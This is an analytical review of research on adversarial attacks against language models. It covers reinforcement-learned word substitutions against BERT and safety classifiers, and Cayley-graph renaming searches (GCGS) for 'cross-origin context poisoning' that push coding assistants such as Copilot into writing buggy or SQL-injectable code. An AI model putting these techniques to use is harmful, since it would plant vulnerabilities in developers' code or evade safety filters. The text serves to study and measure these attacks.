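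Training made a much bigger difference for the paraphrasing model of Roth and colleagues. With 48 rewrites allowed per sentence and the same method of generating text, the model misled a film-review classifier on 14.5% of sentences before training and 85.5% afterwards. On short pieces of financial news, the figure rose from 11.3% to 88.1%. These are the best of three training runs. The untrained paraphraser was a weak starting point because it was only meant to restate the sentence and had not learned from the classifier's replies. In RL-ATTACK, the search tests each suggestion on the target model and keeps the most damaging ones, so the suggestions it keeps suit the target even when their source is untrained, which leaves less for training to improve. That would also explain why Zang and colleagues gained so little from training.

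Chen and colleagues present the learned substitutions as tailored to a particular target model. The language-inference results don't test this, because each attacker was tested only on the classifier it had trained against. Each attacker may instead have learned the weaknesses of BERT classifiers in general. Testing an attacker on a different classifier would help distinguish these possibilities. It would also show whether the training, whose queries are not included in the averages, has to be repeated for every target.

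### Where the rest of the lead comes from

The untrained attacker and BERT-ATTACK both rank the words first and use BERT to suggest substitutions, but on the matched set the untrained attacker left 3.0% of answers correct and BERT-ATTACK left 7.9%. The most likely reason is that RL-ATTACK permits more changes. TextFooler accepts only close synonyms with the same part of speech, and BERT-ATTACK at least removes common function words from its suggestions. RL-ATTACK, as Chen and colleagues describe it, accepts any token in the vocabulary, including fragments of words. In one of their examples, the attacker replaces the full stop at the end of a hypothesis with a letter. BERT had correctly classified the hypothesis as following from the premise, with 92% confidence, but after the change it classified it as neutral, with 58%.

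RL-ATTACK also hides the words it is about to replace, while BERT-ATTACK leaves them visible. Li and colleagues explain the difference with the sentence "I like the cat." If "cat" is hidden, the rest of the sentence gives BERT no basis for ranking it above "dog". Leaving "cat" visible makes BERT's suggestions more likely to be related to it in meaning.

Part of the gap may come from how the figures were collected. The TextFooler results are identical to those published in 2019, and all but two of the BERT-ATTACK results match the original paper, so Chen and colleagues seem to have copied them instead of rerunning the attacks on their own classifiers. For BERT-ATTACK's post-attack accuracy on SNLI, Li and colleagues reported 7.4%, while Chen and colleagues give 5.73%. For the share of words changed on the mismatched set, Li and colleagues reported 8.0%, while Chen and colleagues give 4.6%.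 The 5.73% may be a copying error, since it is also the SNLI result for the untrained attacker.

The reported sizes of the changes aren't comparable either. RL-ATTACK changed 5.1% of the tokens on SNLI, against 18.5% of the words for TextFooler. The 5.1% makes sense only if the count covers both sentences of the pair, because changing one word of an eight-word hypothesis is already a 12.5% change. On MNLI, RL-ATTACK's rate works out to about one changed token per attack, which is still a small edit. The untrained attacker changed slightly more, 4.5% of tokens on the matched set against 3.2% after training.

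### Whether the right answer survives

Loose substitutions work badly in language inference because they can easily change the correct label. *Is BERT Really Robust?* gives the example of a hypothesis about a running "kid" that follows from its premise. If "girl" replaces "kid", the hypothesis no longer follows, because the premise doesn't say whether the child is a girl.

Earlier attacks had this problem even with their filters. In a test by Li and colleagues, people labeling MNLI pairs chose the expected answer for 90% of the original pairs but only 70% of those changed by BERT-ATTACK. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues showed people single substitutions in context, taken from attacks on news and review classifiers, and asked whether each preserved the meaning. The average rating reached "somewhat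 agree" for 24% of TextFooler's substitutions but only 7% of BERT-ATTACK's. The share was 3% for BAE, another attack that uses BERT's suggestions, even though BAE requires a very high similarity score for the whole sentence.

The wording of that question matters, since *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) points out that people may call two sentences "similar" just because most of the words are the same. A substitution can also change a sentence's meaning without changing its correct label, so the ratings don't mean that 93% of BERT-ATTACK's substitutions made the original label wrong.

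Chen and colleagues report no human check of their changed pairs and list the lack of a grammar constraint as a limitation. Their evidence that meaning survives is an average similarity score of 0.65 to 0.73. That is higher than for TextFooler or BERT-ATTACK, but the encoder is unreliable on very short texts, and the comparison may again be between whole pairs and single hypotheses. Replacing a full stop with a stray letter clearly does not change the right answer, so some of the errors are real. But training improved the results by less than four points, and if even a small share of the new successes were like the "ducks" example, training's true contribution would be smaller still.

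The reward can include constraints. Roth and colleagues gave their model no reward for a rewrite that failed any of several automatic checks, including checks for grammar, similarity to the original and contradiction of it. During development, the model got around these checks by producing very short sentences or by softening a statement with a word like "however", and the researchers had to add rules against both. Even then, people judged that only 59% of the successful rewrites they checked kept their original label, compared with 50% for the strongest word-substitution attack tested.

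### Text-generating models and training settings

On models that write text, the trained attacker beat the untrained one in all six settings. On GPT-5.4-mini, its lead was 5.1 percentage points when one safety classifier judged the replies, but only 0.4 when another did. Chen and colleagues didn't test the newest large models, because they expected the providers to ban their accounts.

Chen and colleagues also used this task to look for the best training settings. They tried 99 configurations, combining 11 values of α, three limits on the number of changed tokens and three rewards. The first reward was the plain fall in probability, the second squeezed that fall into a range between 0 and 1, and the third gave more weight to texts on which the target model had been confident. Post-attack accuracy ranged from 64% to 80%, and no reward, value of α or limit was consistently better. With only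 50 test prompts, chance alone could produce much of that spread. They therefore chose the simplest reward and the smallest limit, without claiming that these were the best.

Results on the 50 prompts were also a poor predictor of how an attacker would do on new prompts. Four trained attackers each left 68% of the answers safe on the 50 prompts, but on a separate set they left between 2% and 22% safe.

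## Searching combinations of variable names with a Cayley graph

Attacks that substitute words can accidentally change the right answer, as replacing "birds" with "ducks" did in the language-inference example. Code mostly avoids this problem, because renaming a variable consistently doesn't change what the program does. But models that read or write code still depend somewhat on variable names, because names in real code usually describe what they stand for.

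*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) treats renaming variables and adding dead code, which has no effect on the result, as the two changes that an attacker can safely make without analysing what a program does. Together, these changes can produce a vast number of equivalent programs, and the attacker has to find one that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. The simplest approach is to make the changes at random and send each new program to the model.

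Greedy Cayley Graph Search (GCGS), first posted by Štorek and colleagues at Columbia University in March 2025, is more selective. It tries single renamings first, then combines them, starting with those that lowered the model's confidence most. Štorek and colleagues describe the possible combinations using group theory, the branch of mathematics that studies operations one can combine and undo. The vocabulary is useful, but the search itself uses very little group theory.

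### Renamings as a group

This short program multiplies a price by a number of items:

```
def cost(price, count):
    total = price * count
    return total
```

It has three variables. Suppose the attacker has one new name for each:

- a: price → fee
- b: count → number
- c: total → result

These three renamings are the generators, the basic moves from which the attacker builds all the others. Each generator has an inverse that undoes it. The inverse of a, written a⁻¹, changes "fee" back to "price". The composition b·a means making move a first and then move b. The identity, written e, changes nothing, so a⁻¹·a = e.

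A collection of moves is a group if it contains the identity and an inverse for every move, and if composing any two of its moves gives another move in the collection. (Composition also has to be associative, but that's always true of moves made one after another.)

Štorek and colleagues use the free group, whose elements are all the sequences of the generators and their inverses. Two sequences count as the same element only if cancelling neighbouring inverses makes them identical. For example, b·a⁻¹·a is the same element as b, but b·a and a·b are different elements, and so are a and a·a. The free group is the right choice if an attacker can compose renamings without restrictions, as Štorek and colleagues assume.

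A Cayley graph shows a group as a network of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Each vertex is an element of the group, here a sequence of renamings, and each edge adds one renaming or inverse to the sequence. The original program is at e, and six edges lead from it to a, b, c and their inverses. From a, one edge leads back to e and the other five lead to longer sequences, such as b·a and c⁻¹·a.

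There are therefore six vertices one step from the original program, 30 two steps away and 150 three steps away. With k generators, the number of vertices exactly n steps away is

2k · (2k − 1)^(n − 1)

This graph is a tree, which means that it has no loops. Once neighbouring inverses have cancelled, there is only one way to write each element of a free group, so only one direct route leads to each vertex and the only way back is to retrace it. The tree is also infinite, because the attacker can always add another move that doesn't cancel the last one. Even a, a·a, a·a·a and so on form an endless branch. (Some other attacks use trees or graphs too, but they arrange whole prompts that a second model has rewritten.)

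### How well the tree fits real programs

The original program and the first three levels of the tree make up 187 vertices. Those vertices contain only eight different programs, because each of the three variables has either its old name or its new one.

Many of the duplicates arise because renamings of different variables usually commute. Changing "price" and then "count" gives the same program as changing "count" and then "price", but b·a and a·b are separate vertices. An attacker can rename m variables in m! different orders (120 for five variables), and each order has its own vertex even though they all give the same program.

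Other duplicates arise because some moves do nothing. The second a in a·a has no effect, since the program no longer contains the name "price". Likewise, a⁻¹ has no effect on the original program, which never contained "fee".

The eight programs would fit better on the corners of a cube, where each edge represents one renaming. A cube has loops, so it isn't a tree. More generally, if no names clash, the number of versions is finite and follows the same formula as for word substitutions, with variables in place of words.

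Štorek and colleagues write that Cayley graphs naturally handle cases where different sequences produce the same code. This is true in general, since adding the rule b·a = a·b would merge the vertices for those two sequences. But a free group has no such rules, so its graph merges only sequences that become identical when neighbouring inverses cancel.

Name clashes are a more serious problem for the model. Suppose a fourth renaming, d, changes "count" to "price". Applied to the original program, d would give the function two inputs with the same name, so the Python code wouldn't run. After a, the name "price" is free and d works. So d·a gives a valid program while a·d doesn't, which means these two renamings don't commute and the attacker can't compose renamings freely after all. A renaming that causes a clash also has no inverse, because once two variables share a name, the name alone no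 longer shows which occurrences used to be "count".

One way to repair the model would be to swap names instead of replacing them. Swapping two ordinary variable names everywhere never causes a clash, and repeating the swap undoes it. With a fixed list of names, the swaps would generate a finite group. The programs could then be the vertices of a Schreier graph, which is related to the Cayley graph, with an edge for each swap.

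GCGS uses a simpler rule when it combines renamings. It adds a new one only if neither the old name nor the new name appears in an earlier step. This stops it from renaming a variable twice or giving two variables the same new name. The rule also excludes some valid programs, such as d·a, in which one variable takes over another's old name. These programs might be especially good at misleading a model, since a familiar name would stand for something else.

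Štorek and colleagues say inverses let the search undo earlier choices. The rule seems to prevent this, because an inverse contains both names of the renaming it would undo. Each walk through the tree therefore renames a variable at most once.

### Choosing names and scoring them

The group theory applies to any change that preserves a program's behaviour, but Štorek and colleagues tested only renamings, and they say it's unclear how well the search would work with other changes. Renamings offer more possibilities than changes to the order in which a program runs, and each one alters the code by a small, known amount. The attacker can rename functions, their parameters, ordinary variables and the named parts of classes.

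Štorek and colleagues took the new names from real code. For classifiers, they used each classifier's training data, so that its errors wouldn't simply be a reaction to unfamiliar names. The test sets for code-writing models were too small to supply enough names, so the researchers used CodeSearchNet, a large collection of published code. Some functions in those test sets come with sample calls and results. When the attacker renames such a function, it also updates the name in the sample calls. Otherwise, the experiment would partly measure how the model handles a prompt that contradicts itself.

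GCGS ranks renamings by the model's confidence, written α, and looks for the lowest value. For a classifier, α is the probability of the right class. For a model that writes code, it is the average log probability of the tokens in the output:

α = (1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens and yₜ is the token at position t. For the three tokens in the earlier example, the average was about −0.34. Raising e to that power gives about 0.71, a kind of typical probability per token. Its reciprocal, about 1.41, is the perplexity, a common measure of a model's uncertainty. Sorting outputs from highest to lowest perplexity gives the same order as sorting them from lowest to highest α, so the search can use either.

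Averaging token probabilities can obscure a large drop at an important token. Suppose the model writes 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99. If a renaming lowers one token's probability to 0.30, the geometric mean falls only to 0.984. That token might be the comparison operator that determines whether the program is correct, yet a harmless change in the wording of a comment could lower the average more.

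The test of success also differs between classification and code generation. A classifier with two classes changes its answer when the probability of the right class falls below 0.5. Generated code has no such threshold, so the attacker has to run it. The published algorithm stops when the model's output differs from the original, but two different programs can both be correct. In the main experiments on code generation, an attack succeeded only if the new code failed tests that the original code had passed.

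In every successful attack with the unguided search, which needs no log probabilities, exactly one name had changed. This suggests that the unguided search never combines renamings at all. (The labels can be confusing. In an earlier version of the paper, "GCGS" on a code-writing task meant this unguided search, and "GCGS+P" meant the one guided by perplexity.)

### The monotonicity claim

GCGS relies on the idea that renamings which lower the model's confidence separately will lower it further together. For an original program c and two such renamings gᵢ and gⱼ, Štorek and colleagues state this as

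min(α(gᵢ(c)), α(gⱼ(c))) ≥ α(gᵢ·gⱼ(c))

If one renaming lowers the probability of the right class to 0.70 and another lowers it to 0.78, then the program with both should score 0.70 or less. The inequality doesn't require a large effect, and a combined score of 0.69 would satisfy it. (Submodularity is a different property, since it limits how fast the gains can grow.)

Štorek and colleagues argue that models rely partly on superficial patterns in code, and that each renaming disrupts more of them. That's plausible, but a second renaming could also restore a pattern. For example, a classifier might lose confidence when one variable in a shopping program has a name from networking code. If the attacker then gives all the other variables networking names too, the classifier may regain some confidence because the names are consistent again.

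To test the claim, Štorek and colleagues used a t-test, a standard way of checking whether chance could explain an average difference. They report a p-value below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. To see what that means, let D be the amount by which the combined score falls below the lower of the two single scores:

D = min(α(gᵢ(c)), α(gⱼ(c))) − α(gᵢ·gⱼ(c))

If D really averaged zero, a result this strong would occur less than twice in ten billion tests. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation for the average fall. But the p-value depends on the number of pairs as well as on the size of the effect, because the test calculates

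t = average of D ÷ (standard deviation of D ÷ √number of pairs)

As a made-up example, suppose D averages 0.02 over 1,000 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then t is about 6.3 and the p-value is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, close to the reported limit. But if D follows a bell curve, it is negative for about 42% of the pairs. For those pairs, using both renamings would leave the model more confident than using only the better one. Testing more pairs would shrink the p-value without making the claim more likely to hold for a particular pair.

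So the test supports the inequality only on average, and the inequality can still fail for any given pair of renamings. The test also covers only pairs, whereas the search may combine more. To rely on the claim at every step, an attacker would need the inequality to hold when gⱼ is itself a combination of earlier renamings. Štorek and colleagues report that confidence kept falling as combinations got longer, but they acknowledge that this may not hold for all model architectures. Even if confidence falls at every step, it may level off before the model makes a mistake.

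In practice, the chains are short. Successful attacks on classifiers that looked for defects in code changed 1.6 to 2.0 names on average, depending on the model. The averages were 2.8 to 4.1 for classifiers that judged whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and 1.1 to 3.5 on two sets of programming problems. The tendency therefore only has to last for a few steps, so its lack of a guarantee matters less than it would in a deeper search.

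### The two phases on an example

Suppose a defect classifier correctly labels the "cost" program as defect-free, with a probability of 0.92. The attacker randomly samples five renamings, including one for the function's name. The names and numbers in this example are invented.

In the first phase, which Štorek and colleagues call shallow exploration, the attacker applies each renaming separately to the original program and stores the score:

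| Renaming | Probability of "no defect" |
|---|---|
| count → flag | 0.70 |
| count → node | 0.74 |
| total → index | 0.78 |
| price → label | 0.85 |
| cost → parse | 0.93 |

If any of these had changed the classifier's answer, the attack would have ended there. None did, so the search moves on to the second phase, deep greedy composition. It goes back to the original program and adds renamings in the order of the table, from the lowest score up:

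1. It applies count → flag. The score is 0.70, as the first phase has already shown.
2. It skips count → node, because "count" already has a new name. This is the conflict that the no-reuse rule is meant to prevent.
3. It adds total → index, and the score falls to 0.58.
4. It adds price → label. The score falls to 0.46, and the classifier now reports a defect.

Assuming the attacker reuses the result for count → flag, the attack took eight queries: one for the original program, five for the single renamings and two for the combinations. The search never needed cost → parse, which had slightly raised the classifier's confidence.

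If adding price → label had instead raised the score from 0.58 to 0.61, the published algorithm would still have kept the renaming, because it never compares the new score with the previous one. It would then have added cost → parse, the last item on the list. Dropping any renaming that raises the score would be a simple improvement, and it would need no extra queries because the attacker already has the score. The algorithm relies on the monotonicity claim instead of making this check.

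If the whole list fails, the search draws another sample of renamings and tests each separately. It keeps the old scores and adds the new ones to the same list. For example, if total → token is in the new sample and scores 0.66, the next walk starts from the original program again, applies total → token and then count → flag, and skips total → index. The two phases alternate until the attack succeeds or uses up its query budget.

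This search needs few queries because it fixes the order of the renamings before combining them. A full greedy search would test all the remaining renamings again after each change. With ten variables and 20 new names for each, its first three rounds would take 200, 180 and 160 queries, or 540 in total. If GCGS tested the same 200 single renamings, it would need only two more queries for the combinations. In practice, it can use fewer by testing only a sample of the single renamings.

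*Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) takes the approach that needs more computation. Its attack, GraphCodeAttack, inserts small pieces of code that don't affect what the program does. It finds these pieces from the model's responses to sample programs. At each step, it chooses the piece and position that together lower the model's confidence most. GCGS is closer to PWWS, the word-substitution method that measures the effect of every substitute before changing anything.

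A fixed order relies on scores that measure each renaming's effect on the original program, so it can become outdated after the first change. Once "count" has become "flag", total → index might have no effect, while price → label alone might be enough to change the answer. A full greedy search would rescore the remaining renamings and choose price → label next. GCGS would first change "total" unnecessarily and reach price → label one step later.

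The search also tests only a few of the possible combinations. The five renamings in the example can produce 23 different changed programs, since "count" has three possible names and the other three names have two options each. GCGS would test at most eight of them: the five single renamings and then the first two, three and four compatible renamings on the list. It would never test only the pair price → label and cost → parse, even if that pair flipped the answer.

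### Learning good renamings in advance

A random sample will include many useless renamings. Štorek and colleagues noticed that certain renamings tend to work across many similar programs, so they added an optional warm-up stage that looks for them. Like the training stage of RL-ATTACK, it uses many queries before the attack to save some during it, but it produces only a list of names and doesn't require training an attacking model.

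The attacker needs a collection of programs similar to the ones they plan to attack, along with the right answers. The warm-up splits this collection into a training set and a smaller validation set, and then works as follows:

1. Choose random replacement names for the variables in the training programs and measure how much each replacement lowers the model's confidence.
2. Average the falls for each replacement over the whole training set. If a name lowers the probability by 0.30 in one program and 0.10 in another but raises it by 0.04 in a third, its average fall is 0.12.
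3. Take the replacements with the largest average falls and use them in a GCGS attack on the validation programs.
4. Repeat with new random names, and keep the set that does best in validation. Stop when the validation results get worse or after a fixed number of rounds.

The attack then draws its first sample from the winning set instead of from all possible names. The validation step is useful because a name can do well on the training programs by luck, especially when the warm-up has tried many names. Štorek and colleagues also tried choosing names at random, favoring the more damaging ones, but taking the best few worked better.

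For defect detection, the researchers used 1,000 training programs and 100 validation programs, about 4% of the dataset. For comparing two pieces of code, they used 4,000 and 200. They kept these programs out of the target classifiers' training data. Although the collection is fairly small, the warm-up took between about 970,000 and 1.66 million queries, depending on the task and the model.

Based on the average number of queries per attack with and without the warm-up, an attacker would have to carry out roughly 1,600 to 17,000 attacks before the warm-up saved as many queries as it used. This estimate leaves out the warm-up's other benefit, a higher success rate. An attacker who runs a similar model locally could do the warm-up on that model, where queries take only computing time. The warm-up took about 14 hours on a single graphics processor. But the resulting list would help only if the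 same names also mislead the real target.

The warm-up can make the second phase, searching the tree of combinations, almost unnecessary. Against CodeT5+, a small language model that Štorek and colleagues trained to detect defects, successful attacks after a warm-up changed an average of 1.05 names. Every successful attack changes at least one name, so at least about 95% of them changed exactly one. Nearly all these successes therefore came from knowing which single renamings to try.

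### Earlier attacks on code models

Štorek and colleagues compared GCGS with four earlier black-box attacks that also rename variables. The attacks differ mainly in where they get new names and how they decide which to keep.

MHM, from 2020, picks a variable and a new name for it at random. It always accepts a change that makes the wrong answer more likely, and it sometimes accepts one that makes the wrong answer less likely, which helps it escape dead ends. MHM is a version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of drawing random samples in statistics.

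ALERT (2022) uses a language model to generate new variable names from the surrounding code, so that they look natural to a programmer. It starts with a greedy search that replaces the most influential variables first, and switches to a genetic algorithm if that fails.

WIR-Random, also from 2022, ranks variables by how much each affects the model's confidence, much as TextFooler ranks words. It then gives the variables random new names in that order. This takes few queries, but the ranking doesn't show which new names would work.

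RNNS, from 2023, collects variable names from real code and represents each as a point in an embedding space. It uses the results of earlier attempts to predict where in that space to find names that could mislead the model, then tries the names closest to the predicted point. Unlike the warm-up, it learns while attacking a program and needs no separate training stage.

All four use a classifier's probabilities to guide the search. Štorek and colleagues consider such attacks too resource-intensive for models that write code, which output a long series of tokens instead of a single label. GCGS reduces that series to one average, so it can use the same two phases for both kinds of model.

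## How the Cayley graph search did on five coding tasks

Štorek and colleagues developed GCGS to test an attack on AI coding assistants, which suggest or write code inside a developer's editor. When a developer asks for a new function, the assistant sends the language model the request along with existing code from the project, so that the new function fits in with the rest. Some of that code may come from people the developer barely knows.

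The attacker is one of these people, a contributor with permission to change the shared code, who renames a variable. The program behaves exactly as before, so reviewers and automated tests find nothing wrong, and the victim receives the change. The next time the victim asks the model for a function, the prompt includes the renamed variable, and the model writes code with a bug or a security hole. Štorek and colleagues call this cross-origin context poisoning, or XOXO. It's hard to trace because the faulty code appears in the victim's own work.

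### The route into the prompt

The researchers intercepted the network traffic of seven coding assistants, including GitHub Copilot and Cursor, to find out what they send. All seven added code from the file the developer was editing, and the first version of the paper lists six that also took code from other files. None offered a way to view, limit or log the code it had gathered. The model received everything as one long text that didn't show who had written which part.

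An attacker can intercept their own assistant's traffic in the same way and build a copy of the victim's setup. They need to know which assistant and model the victim uses and roughly what the victim will work on next, which a project's list of requested features may reveal. They can then try renamings on the copy and change the real project only once one works. This may take thousands of queries, but none of them goes through the victim's account.

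Štorek and colleagues demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot, using a small web application with an unwritten search feature. With the original code in the prompt, Copilot suggested a database query that handled the user's search text safely. After the researchers renamed one shared variable, it suggested a query that let visitors run their own database commands, a flaw known as SQL injection. The result was the same in repeated sessions and when the variable was in a different file. Copilot's existing filter against insecure suggestions didn't stop this one.

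The researchers reported the problem to GitHub, and their later tests suggest that GitHub has fixed this particular attack. The demonstration shows that XOXO could work in a real product, but one example can't show how often it works, so the researchers used benchmarks to measure that.

### Five tasks and what counts as success

| Task | What the model has to do | When the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
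| HumanEval+ (164 problems) | write a short Python function from a description | the function fails at least one test |
| MBPP+ (378 problems) | write a short Python function from a description | the function fails at least one test |
| CWEval-Python | write a Python function that is easy to make insecure | the function works but fails at least one security test |
| Defect detection | say whether a C function has a security flaw | the answer changes from right to wrong |
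| Clone detection | say whether two pieces of code do the same thing | the answer changes from right to wrong |

In the first three tasks, the prompt imitates one from a coding assistant. It contains three solved problems, chosen at random from the same benchmark, followed by the problem the model must solve. The instructions tell the model to follow the naming and style of the solved problems and to reuse their functions if possible. The attacker renames things in the solved problems.

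*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) has one set of tests for whether code works and another for whether it is secure, because a function that does nothing would be secure but useless. As Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, the security tests run the finished code on a malicious input, so code doesn't fail just because it resembles something insecure. An XOXO attack on CWEval succeeds only if the new code still works but is no longer secure.

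Štorek and colleagues attacked eight models on these three tasks: GPT 4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and six models with downloadable weights and 7 to 33 billion parameters. For the two classification tasks, they used three much smaller models, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5+, and trained each for the task. In the first version of the paper, the general-purpose models they tried on these tasks did no better than guessing.

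The trained classifiers weren't much better at finding defects. They classified only 62–63% of the C functions correctly, compared with 85–97% accuracy on clone detection. A defect classifier this close to chance probably assigns low confidence to many of its correct answers, so an attacker may be able to change them with little effort.

### Bugs and vulnerabilities

Across the eight models, XOXO turned an average of 83.67% of correct answers on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ into buggy ones, and 52.26% of secure functions on CWEval into vulnerable ones. The individual results below average slightly higher, at 84.2% and 52.5%. The table gives the success rate of GCGS and, in brackets, the rate for the unguided search, which tries single renamings at random.

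| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | CWEval-Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | – (92.00%) | – (98.42%) | – (40.00%) |
| GPT 4.1 | 81.82% (–) | 40.69% (–) | 50.00% (–) |
| Codestral 22B | 78.70% (74.15%) | 99.36% (98.99%) | 62.58% (60.30%) |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 90.73% (88.36%) | 99.89% (99.55%) | 66.67% (64.44%) |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 85.69% (76.90%) | 96.41% (95.27%) | 63.97% (66.67%) |
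| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.11% (93.73%) | 99.88% (99.88%) | 54.00% (48.89%) |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 76.03% (70.84%) | 84.53% (81.29%) | 55.00% (48.33%) |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 50.63% (43.50%) | 75.37% (73.17%) | 27.69% (23.08%) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 didn't supply the log probabilities that GCGS needs, but the unguided search still misled it on almost every MBPP+ problem. GCGS is the stronger attack, yet it misled GPT 4.1 on only 40.69% of them, so GPT 4.1 must have been more resistant on these problems.

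On HumanEval+, GPT 4.1 was far less resistant. Every other model in the table did worse on MBPP+ than on HumanEval+, and Štorek and colleagues couldn't explain the exception. In the first version of their paper, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, showed the opposite pattern to GPT 4.1, with success rates of 33.81% on HumanEval+ and 66.43% on MBPP+. One model's results may therefore not predict another's well, even when both come from the same company. Model size also seems to matter, since the larger DeepSeek and Qwen models were harder to mislead than the smaller ones on both bug benchmarks.

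The search tried many renamings per problem to reach these rates. Attacks on Claude averaged 145 queries on HumanEval+ and 4,690 on CWEval, so fewer than one in 100 of the renamings tried on HumanEval+ caused a bug, and fewer than one in 4,000 on CWEval caused a vulnerability. A contributor who happened to rename a variable would be very unlikely to cause either. The CWEval rates are also imprecise, because the models solved only 36–52% of a small set of problems before the attack, so a single function can change the rate by several percentage points.

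These results are all for temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of tokens, and at 0 the model takes the most probable token each time. Assistants usually use low settings (Copilot's was 0.1). Štorek and colleagues found the models easier to mislead at temperature 1, and they treat their main results as a lower bound. However, at temperature 1 a model sometimes gets a problem wrong without any renaming, and a search that queries the model hundreds of times will probably run into such an error.

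#### What the faulty code looks like

Many of the bugs were small. On 48.72% of HumanEval+ problems and 22.64% of MBPP+ problems, at least one model wrote faulty code that still passed more than 90% of the tests. On 22 problems, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the most resistant model on HumanEval+, wrote code that failed exactly one test, and a developer could easily miss such a bug.

Some of the failures may not be real bugs, though. In the paper's main example, Claude had to write a function that computes the coefficients of a polynomial's derivative. After the attack, the function failed only when the polynomial was a constant. It returned a zero, while the test presumably expected an empty list. The renaming did change what Claude wrote, but the new answer seems reasonable, since the derivative of a constant is zero and the problem description didn't mention this case.

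The vulnerabilities are less debatable. They covered 17 types, and in the examples that Štorek and colleagues examined, the model had usually left out a safety check. For instance, GPT 4.1 had to write a function that puts a user's text into the header of a web response. With the original prompt, its function rejected text containing line breaks. After the attacker renamed another function in the prompt, GPT 4.1 omitted this check, which would allow a user to add their own headers or alter the page. Missing checks are hard to notice in a review because the remaining code looks normal.

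In one example from the first version, the attacker renamed a variable to include the name of an outdated hash algorithm, although the surrounding function had nothing to do with hashing. DeepSeek Coder then used this algorithm for a security certificate, where it had previously chosen a secure one. The name's meaning seems to have influenced the model's choice. In that version's two other examples, the new name had no obvious connection with the flaw.

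#### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all eight models with newer ones. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran CWEval on 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5, without attacking them. In each of the seven families they studied, the newest generation wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the oldest did. But every family still produced some working code that was insecure.

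That doesn't show whether newer models also resist renamings. In a later test on four types of vulnerability, *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found XOXO far less effective than its own renaming attack. But this result compares two attacks, so it doesn't show whether the models had become harder to mislead.

### How much the guidance adds

The unguided search accounts for most of the success on code-writing tasks. On HumanEval+, GCGS raised the success rate over the unguided search by 2.4 to 8.8 percentage points for the six open models, or about five points on average. The largest gain was on DeepSeek Coder 33B, where the unguided search failed on 23.1% of problems and GCGS failed on 14.3%. GCGS also used slightly fewer queries on all six models.

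On MBPP+, the average gain was only about 1.2 points. The unguided search had already misled four of the six models on more than 95% of problems, so there was little room to improve. On CWEval, the average gain was about three points, but repeated runs of the same attack differed by two to nine points. GCGS did slightly worse than the unguided search on DeepSeek Coder 33B, which Štorek and colleagues attribute to the small number of problems.

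GCGS also seems to have rarely needed to go deep into the graph, judging by how few names it changed. In the first version of the paper, successful GCGS attacks on open models changed an average of 1.1 to 1.8 names on MBPP+, depending on the model. For the model with the lowest average, 1.14, at least 86% of successful attacks must have changed exactly one name. The averages were higher on HumanEval+, at 1.5 to 2.4 names, which is consistent with the larger gains there.

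In another experiment in the first version, Štorek and colleagues measured the value of combinations directly by stopping GCGS from combining renamings. The restricted search needed 3.74 times as many queries on average and failed on 18.96% of the examples where the full search had succeeded. This effect is larger than in any of the code-writing comparisons above, so it may come mainly from the classifiers, some of which took four or more renamings to mislead.

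#### A larger lead on classifiers

On the classification tasks, the researchers could compare GCGS with the four earlier renaming attacks. RNNS had the highest success rate of the four on every model. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets. The last column shows results for GCGS after the optional warm-up, which looks for useful names in advance.

| Task and model | RNNS | GCGS | GCGS with warm-up |
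|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, CodeBERT | 73.97% (479) | 93.18% (259) | 97.17% (167) |
| Defects, GraphCodeBERT | 86.51% (331) | 94.11% (229) | 97.22% (147) |
| Defects, CodeT5+ | 86.59% (355) | 97.76% (177) | 99.89% (46) |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 42.87% (1,036) | 72.27% (1,032) | 80.97% (728) |
| Clones, GraphCodeBERT | 44.91% (967) | 64.02% (1,150) | 83.19% (545) |
| Clones, CodeT5+ | 46.90% (1,045) | 65.34% (1,078) | 69.04% (835) |

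The clone-detection results are the best evidence for GCGS. The classifiers were fairly accurate before the attack. Of the pairs CodeBERT had judged correctly, GCGS misled it on 72.27% and RNNS on 42.87%, with almost the same number of queries. On defect detection, the lead over RNNS was smaller on all three models. An attacker limited to very few queries might still prefer WIR-Random, which starts by ranking the variables. It needed only about 230 queries on clone detection, but its success rate was 25–32%.

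This comparison shares a weakness with early comparisons of word-substitution attacks: the methods differ in more than their search. ALERT, for example, looks for natural-sounding names, while GCGS can use any name from the classifier's training data. Some of GCGS's lead may come from having more names, or more damaging ones, to choose from. Running all five searches with the same list of names would show how much.

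The warm-up also helped when the attacker ran it on a different model. Štorek and colleagues tested this on defect detection, using each classifier to find names for attacks on the other two, and the average success rate was 97.89%. Names that worked against GraphCodeBERT misled CodeBERT 97.90% of the time with only 82 queries. But the savings varied. Attacks on CodeT5+ took 160 or 178 queries with names from another model, compared with 177 without a warm-up and 46 with names from CodeT5+ itself. All three models are small classifiers trained on the same data, so names may carry over less well between models that have less in common.

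The first version of the paper combined these classification results with the code-writing ones into a single average success rate of 83.09% over five tasks and eleven models. That is slightly higher than its tables give. The best attack on each model has an average success rate of 81.5% if the five tasks are weighted equally, and 79.9% if every combination of model and task is. A single average isn't very informative here, because it combines a rate of about 98% for defect classifiers with one of about 55% for vulnerabilities, and no model took part in all five tasks.

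### How noticeable the renamings are

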